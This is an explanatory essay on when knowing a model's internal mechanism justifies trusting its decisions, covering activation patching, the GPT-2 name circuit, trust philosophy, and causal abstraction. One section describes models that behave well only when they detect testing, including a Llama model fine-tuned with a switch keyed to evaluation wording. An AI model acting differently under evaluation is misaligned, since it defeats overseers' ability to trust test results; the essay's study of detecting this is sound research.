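# When does knowing a model's internal mechanism justify trusting its decisions?

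## What a claim about an internal mechanism says

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Engineers write the procedure that trains the network, but not the steps the network ends up using. Those steps are implicit in the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical standard by which understanding these steps lets a person predict what the network will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it better.

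This research typically results in a mechanism claim, a statement that named internal parts of a model, working in a stated way, produce a stated class of its decisions. The decision class, which is the set of inputs and decisions the claim covers, matters as much as the parts do, because a claim about how a model picks a name in one kind of sentence implies nothing about how it screens job applicants. Whether a true mechanism claim gives anyone a reason to rely on a model depends on what reliance means and on how the researchers got from their experiments to the claim.

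### From text to a decision

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers (12 in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model on which much of this research relies). Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the numbers at each position separately. Every component adds its output to a running total, which later components take as their input. Researchers call these intermediate numbers activations. At the end, the model converts the running total at the last position into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely it is to be the next token. In the simplest case, that next token is the decision, but in a deployed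 product the decision may be a refusal or a diagnosis that runs over many tokens.

Neurons, the single numbers inside an MLP, are poor units to study because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network gives each concept a pattern spread over many neurons. The network can then represent more concepts than it has neurons, provided that few of them are active at once. Researchers call a pattern a feature when they take it to stand for one concept. To find features, they often train a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary.

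Rewriting a model's activations as dictionary entries loses information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries. The model then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. A feature can also miss some cases of the concept it seems to represent. For example, an entry that seems to stand for "begins with e" may not activate on "elephant" because a more specific entry covers that word. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, therefore recommend counting the cases of a concept that a feature misses as well as those it detects.

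To build a probe, a researcher picks a concept in advance and trains a small classifier to detect it from the model's activations. If a probe can tell from GPT-2's activations which of two names has occurred twice, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. Probes detect correlations, so supporting a claim about what produces a decision requires an experiment that interferes with the model. Researchers usually run such experiments on a circuit, a subset of the model's parts and connections said to carry out one task.

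### Removing parts and swapping their activations

The best-known circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues measured performance as the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. This difference, here called the preference, averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences.

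"Interpretability in the Wild" examines how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". The paper traces this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. In outline, some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Others use that signal to steer a last group, the name mover heads, away from "John", and the name movers copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

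Ablation is the simpler way to test such an account. It removes a part's contribution to see how the preference changes. Setting the part's output to zero can also disrupt later parts that may depend on its usual level. Wang and colleagues got noisy results that way, so they instead replaced each output with its average over sentences of the same form containing three unrelated names. The average keeps the information that a name belongs at this position but removes the information about which name appeared twice.

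Activation patching is more selective. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model. In the clean run the model processes the original sentence and the researcher stores its activations. In the corrupted run the model processes a sentence with one key word exchanged: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is now "John". The patched run uses the corrupted sentence again, but the researcher overwrites the output of one part, say a single attention head, with the stored value from the clean run. With invented numbers:

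| Run | Who gives the drink | Preference for "Mary" over "John" |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | John | 3 |
| Corrupted | Mary | −2 |
| Patched | Mary, with one head's output from the clean run | 2 |

Exchanging the name moved the preference by 3 − (−2) = 5. Patching the head moved it back by 2 − (−2) = 4. The patch therefore restored 4/5 of the gap, where 0 means no effect and 1 means full recovery.

A patch can restore an answer that also depends on other parts of the model, so 4/5 is not the head's share of the work. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Patching one late neuron restores the answer completely because the neuron's stored value already contains the contributions of an earlier head and the word "Peace", which are just as indispensable. A patch can also raise the score by damaging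 the model. If it only destroyed the model's ability to tell the two names apart, it would bring the preference from −2 to 0 and score 2/5, which is why Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at each name's logit separately. Patching also only picks up what differs between the two sentences. Both sentences above call for a name, so patching will not reveal the parts that establish that a name comes next.

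The experiment also works in reverse, with corrupted activations copied into the clean run. The version in the table tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while the reverse tests whether the part is necessary to maintain it. The two tests can give different results. If the output needs both parts A and B, restoring A alone has no effect, but corrupting A ruins the output. If either part is enough, restoring A works and corrupting A has no visible effect. *reward-lens* (2026) also applies the method to reward models, which score other models' answers during training, by swapping activations between a preferred answer and a rejected one.

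### What it means to trust a class of decisions

Trust, in what follows, means warranted reliance on a class of decisions without checking each one. Each part of the definition excludes something.

"Without checking" comes from a philosophical account of trust as reliance with little or no monitoring, which *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) adopts. On this account, a physician who redoes every diagnosis before accepting the machine's is using the machine but not trusting it.

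The term "warranted" comes from *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* by Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), who define trust as warranted if the system's actual trustworthiness causes it. They propose testing this by secretly making the system worse and seeing whether people's trust falls. If a doctor trusts a diagnostic tool because of its polished screen, the trust will survive the change, so it was unwarranted even while the tool was good. They also insist that trust always concerns a specific contract, which states what the system is supposed to do and in what context. Here, the decision class serves as that contract.

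An explanation can raise people's trust in a model without giving them good reason to trust it. The user study in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) paired a model that relied on gender and race with explanations made of complex-looking but irrelevant detail. A circuit diagram could plausibly have the same effect on people who cannot evaluate it. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) points out that most research on decision aids studies how users come to trust a system, not whether a given recommendation deserves that trust, so this research is of limited help here.

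Someone deciding whether to rely on a system may want to know how often it is right, whether it is right for an acceptable reason, and whether it will stay right in new conditions. People tend to treat these as one question.

How often a model is right depends on what counts as its decision. GPT-2 small prefers the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of Wang and colleagues' sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on the same task when the next token must be exactly the right name.

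A model can score well on a test for a bad reason. *Model Science* (2025) describes a well-known image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but relied on the snow in the background. Ordinary testing often misses such shortcuts. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that this happens because the test data tend to contain the same misleading cue as the training data.

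The bad reason starts to cost something when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) puts this into a formula. Let h be the system's prediction, y the correct value, and h̄ the prediction after averaging out the cue while the genuine evidence stays fixed. Then, for averages over the cases met in deployment,

E[(h − y)²] = E[(h̄ − y)²] + E[(h − h̄)²].

The left side is the error in deployment. The last term is the variation that the cue causes in the output, which is above zero whenever the system relies on the cue. The equation holds only if, in deployment, the cue adds no information about the right answer beyond the genuine evidence. If it does add some, relying on it may reduce the error.

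The name task shows the same pattern on a small scale. A human reader answers "Mary" because John is the one giving. The circuit in GPT-2 small finds the name that has not been repeated, which gives the same answer in all the test sentences. Wang and colleagues then inserted a sentence that mentioned Mary a second time, and the model preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence mentioned John instead. They used their knowledge of the mechanism to find these failures, though they concede that someone could have found them without it, given enough effort.

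### Five steps from a finding to trust

Five things have to be true before a finding about an internal part can support trust in this sense. They establish that the claim about the mechanism holds for the system people use. People still have to judge whether the mechanism is an acceptable basis for the decisions.

1. The part is involved: its activations vary with the decision. In the name task, the more attention a name mover head gives to a name, the more strongly its output favours that name (a correlation above 0.81). A successful probe also gets this far and no further.

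2. The part causes the decision: changing its activation changes the outcome. Patching and ablation supply this evidence. A negative result counts for less than a positive one. When Zhang and Nanda patched heads one at a time and kept those with clearly unusual effects on the preference, they caught only one of the three name movers, and other ways of corrupting the sentence picked out a partly different set of heads.

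3. The part, together with any others named in the claim, suffices across the decision class. Wang and colleagues kept their circuit, replaced the other attention heads' outputs with averages, and still obtained 87% of the full model's preference. This is the circuit's faithfulness. They left every MLP in place, so the heads suffice only with that help. The figure is also an average over sentences from 15 templates, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that such results hold only for the kinds of prompt tested.

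4. No other route matters. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the preference fell by only 5%, because backup heads that normally do little of this work began copying the name instead. A stricter test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compares the two. They should respond alike. For randomly chosen heads they did, but a deliberate search turned up sets for which the two differed by 3.09, almost the whole of the original preference. By this test the circuit is incomplete. An auditor who had approved the name movers would have approved only one of the routes by which the model can reach its answer.

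5. All this still holds in the deployed system, which may have different weights from the model in the laboratory and will certainly meet other inputs. Neither difference is harmless. In GPT-2 medium, the next larger model of the same family, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads with a direct effect on the output did not attend to the two names as the name movers do. And when they mentioned Mary twice, the heads that normally respond to the repeated "John" responded to the second "Mary" as well, a pattern their analysis had not covered.

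## Arguments over whether a mechanism adds anything to a good track record

If a system has done well in thorough testing, it is fair to ask what an account of its internal parts would add. Philosophers were arguing about this before Wang and colleagues traced their circuit, mostly over computer simulations and medical software. In these arguments, "mechanism" can mean a process in the world, such as the way a drug acts on the body, or a process inside the software. A person can understand either one without understanding the other.

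### The case for relying on results

In 2019, the philosopher Alex London made the best-known argument for relying on results. Doctors long prescribed aspirin knowing that it worked but not exactly how. Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022) say in *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* that this example comes up often in the debate. London holds that medicine is full of such cases, and that results from careful trials are often more dependable than the theories meant to explain them. He adds that preferring an explainable but less accurate model has a drawback, since a less sensitive test misses more sick patients. He thinks a hospital should validate an AI tool for a specific task and use it only for that task.

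*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviews 34 papers on whether medical AI must be explainable. It describes London as the figurehead of those who argue it need not be. The papers span six years and show neither a consensus nor a trend.

Their review also describes a case in which a plausible mechanism misled doctors. After a heart attack, patients with rhythm disturbances died more often than others, so doctors expected drugs that suppressed the disturbances to save lives. As the newsletter Sensible Medicine recounts, they used these drugs for a decade before the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed that the drugs were killing people. The drugs did suppress the disturbances, but they also increased deaths from arrhythmia. An auditor could make the same mistake with an AI model by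 confirming that an internal part suppresses one warning sign of harm without measuring the harm itself.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, supply a theory of knowledge for this position. They start from computer simulations, which have far more steps than a person could check. If believing a result required checking every step, nobody would be justified in believing any simulation's results. They therefore draw on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified when it results from a reliable process, one that tends to produce a high proportion of true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine. A good cup from that machine makes a good cup tomorrow more likely than a lucky cup from an unreliable machine would.

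Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether differently built models agree;
- a history of successful and failed implementations;
- expert knowledge.

They also require reasons for trusting each source, and admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. Part of the list does not apply to a language model, because verification compares a program with the mathematical model it is supposed to implement, and nobody wrote down such a model for how GPT-2 should choose a name.

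Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the account to machine learning and argues that reliability is more than a track record. His example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort ID photographs into criminals and non-criminals. On about 1,850 photographs it scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence against overfitting. Durán still denies that these results could justify believing that a given person is a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and the network's categories have little connection to scientific knowledge of either.

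Durán thinks that looking inside the network would not have helped, because identifying the functions that produced an output does not show that the output is true. But he allows in a footnote that someone might use an explanation method to argue that the network ignored what was scientifically relevant in the photographs. That would be a reason for distrust that the accuracy score could not provide. Durán's own indicators of reliability are all external to the algorithm, but he counts them because they are evidence about whether its outputs will usually be true across an appropriate range of cases. An ablation experiment can also provide such evidence. A reliabilist therefore has no good reason to reject internal evidence, and the disagreement is about how much it adds.

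### Where the comparison with drugs fails

Grote (2023) objects that claims about an AI model's performance do not transfer to new settings in the way that drug trial results do. Blackman and Veerapen cite a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that surpassed expert ophthalmologists during training but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. Durán describes similar trouble with IBM's Watson for Oncology, which had done well in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local clinicians' best diagnosis. Watson may have been right where it disagreed with local doctors, but its record in the United States was not enough to establish that.

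Pierce and colleagues relay another objection, from Véliz and colleagues (2021), that aspirin works the same way from year to year, while many algorithms change as they take in new information, and how they work depends on the people who build them. A developer who updates a model's weights therefore cannot assume that the old track record still applies, and someone would have to check any claim about the mechanism again on the new weights.

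Blackman and Veerapen do not think these differences make explanations necessary. A clinician can compare a patient's age or ethnicity with the training data without knowing how the model works, and a model that gives a sensible-looking explanation can still be wrong. They would rather have developers disclose how they built and tested the model. Such disclosure works for differences that somebody thought to record, but less well for unsuspected patterns.

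Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Hospitals usually send patients with both conditions straight to intensive care, which lowers their risk. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model whose handling of asthma they could see and correct. London replies that the network was right about patients who receive standard care, and that the mistake would be using it to decide who needs care. In either case, someone had to notice what the network had learned about asthma, which its overall accuracy would not have revealed.

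Pierce and colleagues take a middle position, arguing that accuracy is enough to justify treating today's patient but that improving care for future patients requires causal understanding. They add that an accuracy figure means little until everyone knows what the model predicts. A track record therefore needs a clearly stated decision class, as a mechanism claim does. They cite a review of models that predict acute kidney injury, which found 44 different definitions of the condition. Most versions of the standard definition left out urine output, its most informative criterion.

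### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects both black boxes and the usual attempts to explain them. She defines an explanation as a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation matched the original completely, people could use it instead. Otherwise, it is wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and since users do not know which ones, Rudin concludes that they can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

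An imitation can also match a system's outputs while relying on different factors. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin points out that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so an imitation may use race to reproduce the scores of a system that does not use it.

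Rudin's remedy is to use models that people can read in the first place. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype each of 130 entries 1% of the time, independently of one another, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). For certain high-stakes decisions, Rudin suggests forbidding black boxes wherever an interpretable model performs equally well.

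Rudin's evidence is strongest for data that already come in meaningful columns, such as age and number of arrests. For image recognition, she claims only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* replies that many real problems cannot be modelled adequately in an intrinsically readable form. Nobody has a short list of rules that can do what a language model does. *No silver bullet* (2023) objects that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition, and that even models usually called interpretable need explaining. Rudin accepts that no single definition suits every purpose, and lets the meaning vary by field.

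The dilemma about explanations has held up better than the proposed remedy. In *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable*, Guillaud (2026) quotes the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who considers the dilemma unresolved. Kayser-Bril adds that several specialists have turned to studying users' psychology to redesign black boxes so that they inspire trust. Such trust would be unwarranted in Jacovi and Miller's sense, because it would not depend on whether the system is trustworthy.

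*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) offers a reply to the dilemma. It compares neural networks with living things, which biologists study as ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells or molecules. No single level is the correct one, and an account of how the heart pumps blood is not false because it leaves out the molecules. Williams and colleagues would judge an account of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. By that standard an explanation can be incomplete without being wrong, which Rudin's argument does not allow for. But an incomplete explanation supports only some conclusions. It may be enough to show that a model uses criminal history, but showing that the model does not also use race would require an explanation that covers every route by which race could affect the output.

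Williams and colleagues also argue that people don't have to choose between studying behaviour and studying mechanisms. Ablation and patching already depend on observing behaviour, and odd failures in unusual cases can point to the algorithm that produced them.

A model can also be readable without being any good. In *Stop comparing spells*, Mangalam and Kiyono (2026) defend mechanistic reasoning in medicine and separate three properties of a method: whether people can read it, whether it captures a real biological mechanism, and whether people can probe its behaviour systematically. A simple regression built on spurious predictors is readable but wrong, and people may be able to probe a neural network they cannot read. Mangalam and Kiyono worry about a clinician who sees a 73% risk of sepsis for a patient who looks well, and who can only follow the score or ignore it. Systematic probing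 could give the clinician another option, since someone could test beforehand which measurements drive the score and whether they make medical sense. Ablation and patching extend this kind of probing to a model's internal parts.

*From benchmark accuracy to pharmacological credibility* (2026) describes how a deep learning model identified the antibiotic candidate halicin when researchers could say little about why the model had picked it. Halicin gained credibility because researchers then tested it on several pathogens and in infected mice. They checked that individual output before believing it, so they were not trusting the model in the sense used here. This recent success for a black-box model is therefore less relevant to the dispute than it may first seem.

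### What a run of clean tests can establish

For decisions that nobody will check individually, the track record has to come from tests. Suppose that each decision fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean run is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

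After 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, a run with no failures would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. The system may never fail, but at this confidence level the tests cannot rule out about 1,000 failures per million decisions. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

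The bound is much weaker for small groups. If only 30 of the 3,000 tests involved pregnant patients, the failure rate for them could be almost 10%. The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the cases the system will handle in use, and running more tests of the same kind cannot show whether that is true.

Knowing a mechanism can help testers decide where to look for failures. Wang and colleagues used what they knew of a mechanism in GPT-2 small to make the model fail, by writing sentences that mentioned the right name twice. Random sampling from their original templates would never have produced those sentences.

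### Two models with the same test record

Tests are a weaker guide to how a model will behave in use when the model can detect signs that it is being tested. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) analyses whether an evaluator who sees only behaviour can distinguish a model that follows the intended rules everywhere from one that follows them only in situations that look like tests. Santos-Grueiro calls this problem normative indistinguishability.

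Santos-Grueiro's theorem has three assumptions. First, the evaluator observes a finite set of interactions. Second, models can make their behaviour depend on a signal correlated with testing, such as the wording of the instructions. Third, there are two possible models that respond identically in every tested interaction but differently in some others.

This follows because the probability of any test record is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's moves and the model's responses. The evaluator follows the same protocol for both models, and by assumption the models respond with the same probabilities. Each possible record is therefore as likely under one model as under the other, so no method of scoring the records can tell the models apart better than guessing, even if the tests are repeated.

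The theorem depends most on the third assumption, which already grants that the two models differ only where nobody looks. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as conditional, so how much it matters in practice depends on how likely such pairs of models are. He gives two demonstrations.

In the first, simulated agents cross a grid that contains deadly lava. The test layouts always have guardrails, while in deployment the guardrails are present only half the time. One agent avoids lava regardless. The other takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Each agent ran 100,000 episodes in each setting:

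| Agent | Failures in testing | Failures in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids lava regardless | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes shortcuts when guardrails are few | 0.008% | 48.4% |

The second agent's measured failure rate was accurate for layouts with guardrails but about 6,000 times lower than its failure rate in deployment. The number of tests did not cause this discrepancy.

In the second demonstration, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on about 1,500 examples to output the label "refuse" when its instructions mentioned evaluation and "comply" when they mentioned deployment. When the instructions used the exact wording from training, the model chose the intended label for every new request. With reworded instructions, it did so in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. It usually produced no valid label, and the valid ones were almost always "refuse", whichever setting the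 instructions described.

This shows that ordinary fine-tuning can put such a switch into a language model. Santos-Grueiro also takes it as evidence that a preference for simple solutions during training will not reliably keep such switches out. The experiment does not fully support that claim, because he trained the switch in deliberately, and the result does not show how often one would arise by accident. The switch was also crude, because the model had learned particular phrases rather than the idea of being tested. An evaluator who reworded the instructions would have seen that something was wrong.

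Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behaviour can diverge:

V ≤ √(2 × I).

V is the largest difference between testing and deployment in the probability of any set of actions. I is the amount of information the model's observations give about which setting it is in, measured in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. If I is zero, the model cannot behave differently in the two settings. If I is 0.005, V can be no larger than √0.01, or 10 percentage points. Telling two equally likely settings apart with certainty takes about 0.69 nats. A model that never fails in testing but fails 10% of the time in deployment needs only about 0.036 nats, roughly 5% of that amount. Evaluators can therefore limit how much behavior can differ without looking inside the model, by making tests resemble deployment, but small remaining differences between the settings still matter.

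Evaluators could instead add internal evidence to the track record. Santos-Grueiro shows that an evaluator could distinguish two models with identical answers if their activations differed systematically on some of the tested interactions. He does not claim that current interpretability tools can give robust guarantees.

A difference in activations would not by itself show which model misbehaves. Two networks can compute the same answer in different ways for harmless reasons, and a well-behaved model may also detect that a prompt looks like a test. The evaluator would need to find the part of the network that carries the test signal and show that changing it changes the decision. With the lava agents, the evaluator would leave the guardrails in place, lower the agent's internal estimate of how many there are, and see whether it takes the shortcut. In a simulated grid, removing the guardrails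 is easier. Internal evidence adds more when the evaluator does not know what the cue is, or cannot produce a convincing test without it.

Recording activations during the tests may still not be enough. If the parts responsible for the other behaviour stayed inactive throughout, the two models would match in their activations as well as their answers, and the theorem would apply to the longer record too. An evaluator with the weights can force the model into internal states that no test produced, but would then have to show that those states can occur in real use and that no second cue leads to the same switch by another route.

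## Mathematical results on what internal evidence can establish

An evaluator who has a model's weights and activations must still infer its mechanism, and several conflicting explanations may fit the same evidence. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and stated assumptions allow only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether explanations of a model's mechanism are identifiable in this sense. They studied networks small enough for a computer to list and test every candidate explanation.

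### How two circuits can give the same outputs

Their main example is exclusive or (XOR), which takes two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check separately whether only A is 1 and whether only B is 1, and output 1 if either is true.

| A | B | At least one | Both | At least one, but not both | A alone | B alone | A alone or B alone |
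|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The circuits use different intermediate steps, but their outputs (in bold) match on all four inputs. Someone who only needs XOR can rely on either.

The difference between mechanisms matters when the decision class leaves out some inputs. Suppose a hospital's software should prescribe a drug to patients with exactly one of two conditions, because the drug is dangerous for patients with both. If the decision class contains nobody with both conditions, software that prescribes the drug to anyone with at least one condition makes the same decisions as the correct software within that class, so it is equally safe there. But it would endanger any patient who had both. Conflicting explanations therefore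 harm trust only if they disagree about a decision that someone will rely on.

### Listing every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, and found that both of the usual approaches produced more than one explanation of the network. One approach is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interpret its parts. The other is to start with an algorithm and search for where the network carries it out.

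To find circuits, the researchers ran every possible subset of the model's neurons and connections as a separate network. They measured circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model disagree, and found 85 circuits with zero error. Their definition of a circuit lets one circuit contain another, so some of the 85 may differ only by a connection that does nothing.

Each circuit also had many possible readings, 535.8 on average. To read a neuron as a logic gate, a researcher has to pick a cutoff above which its activation counts as 1. In another XOR network of the same size, one neuron was most active when both inputs were 0 and least active when both were 1. It computes "not both" with a cutoff of −0.003 and "neither" with a cutoff of 0.321. Méloux and colleagues accepted a reading only if every neuron's gate was consistent with the gates of the neurons feeding into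 it, and both of these readings met that condition.

Starting from the algorithm gave similar results. In the first network, Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR. Both matched the network's internal states perfectly, giving 159 matches across all combinations of algorithm and location. In the other network, they tried all 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain length, and four matched. Even a single formula could match in more than one place. For example, one of the four needs a neuron that stands for "at least one", and either of two neurons in the first hidden layer would do.

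Méloux and colleagues found more explanations in larger networks. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the counts, but adding gates beyond about four did not lower them further. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

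These are toy networks, so the counts are weak evidence of how many explanations a large language model would have, though researchers have since looked for the same problem in pretrained models. Circuit error is also a weak test because it doesn't include the further ablations that Wang and colleagues used to check their circuit. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal reason for every part that an explanation leaves out. They doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would help, because having one fewer neuron is a poor reason to prefer a completely different explanation.

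They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Classical mechanics has two standard formulations, Lagrange's and Hamilton's, which posit different underlying entities but predict the same experimental results, and this doesn't reduce our trust in bridges. An auditor who wants only to predict the XOR network's answers to the four inputs can use any of the explanations. An engineer who wants to repair the network by editing the neuron that computes "at least one" needs to know which neuron that is, and so does an auditor who wants to predict the network's response to unfamiliar inputs.

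### Swapping values inside an algorithm and a network

Méloux and colleagues matched algorithms to networks using a test from the theory of causal abstraction. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed this theory in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) to give researchers a common language and keep them from telling "just-so" stories unrelated to what happens inside a model. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's activations can be translated into the algorithm's variables so that changing some activations affects the network's output in the same way that changing the corresponding variable affects the algorithm's output.

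Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions, a form of activation patching. They pick two inputs, a base and a source. They run the algorithm on the source, note the value of one variable, and then run it on the base with that value forced in. They do the same in the network with the activations that supposedly stand for the variable. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base and source pairs for which the two final outputs agree:

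IIA = (pairs with the same output after the swap) / (all pairs).

Suppose a researcher thinks a neuron stands for "at least one", but it really stands for "A alone". Take (0, 0) as the base and (0, 1) as the source. At least one input is 1 in the source, so the researcher expects that copying the neuron's value from the source into the base will change the output from 0 to 1. But "A alone" is false in the source, so the copied value is 0 and the network still outputs 0. The researcher's prediction matches the network's output on 10 of the 16 base-source pairs, which gives an IIA of 62.5%. The researcher could not have found this mistake by checking only the network's ordinary outputs.

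Interchange interventions can therefore rule out explanations that ordinary testing cannot, but they may still leave more than one. In Méloux and colleagues' network, all 159 matches had an IIA of 100%.

### When the translation does the work

The result also depends on how complicated the translation is allowed to be. The simplest translation assigns whole neurons to variables. Because networks often spread a concept over many neurons, researchers usually allow a linear translation instead, which amounts to rotating the activations before swapping part of them. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the translation to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit the test becomes empty. A perfect translation exists for any algorithm and any network, provided that:

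- it is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with texts;
- no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer;
- each layer has some activations that lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

If no two inputs produce the same activations, the activations identify the input exactly. A sufficiently complicated translation can use this to determine what the algorithm would output after a swap and set activations that make the network give the same output, regardless of how the network itself solves the task.

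The last condition means that the theorem covers only networks that already give the right answers. Sutter and colleagues dropped this condition in their experiments. They tested Pythia, a family of language models, on the name task that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 small. Their algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. They trained a non-linear translation for each model and measured IIA on held-out sentences.

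The IIA was almost perfect for a model with 410 million parameters whose weights were still random. It was also perfect for untrained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task even when fully trained. In these cases only the translation had learned the task, so a high IIA from a translation this powerful is no reason to trust the model.

A linear translation gave more sensible results. Its IIA stayed low early in training and rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear translations when there is reason to think the model stores the relevant concepts linearly, but other researchers have found concepts that models store non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues also admit they cannot formally justify their intuition that the linear result is more believable. Even a linear translation sometimes had an IIA above the model's accuracy,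 so it too may have learned part of the task.

Testing on sentences with names that had not appeared in training also exposed the problem, because the non-linear translation failed on them. Tests on held-out sentences with familiar names had not revealed this. An auditor could therefore ask for results on new names or topics, and for the score the same method gets on an untrained copy of the model. If the untrained copy does as well, the score is not evidence about the trained one.

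### Checking every step of an explanation

Interchange interventions judge an explanation by the final output. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, argue that a valid explanation should also match what happens in between. They borrow from abstract interpretation, a method that computer scientists use to analyse a program through a simplified version of it. The analyst splits both the network and the explanation into the same number of steps and supplies two translations for each step, one from activations to the explanation's variables and one back again. The explanation then has to satisfy four axioms:

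| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | If the explanation runs from the start, its variables match the network's translated activations after every step |
| Component equivalence | If the explanation starts from the network's actual state before a step, it gives the right state after that step |
| Prefix replaceability | Replacing all the network's steps up to some point with the explanation's leaves the output unchanged |
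| Component replaceability | Replacing any single step of the network with the explanation's leaves the output unchanged |

Each axiom's error rate is the share of inputs on which it fails, and the analyst estimates it from a random sample. Checking steps one at a time is not enough because errors can add up. If 20 steps are each wrong for 5% of inputs, with no overlap, the whole explanation is wrong for every input.

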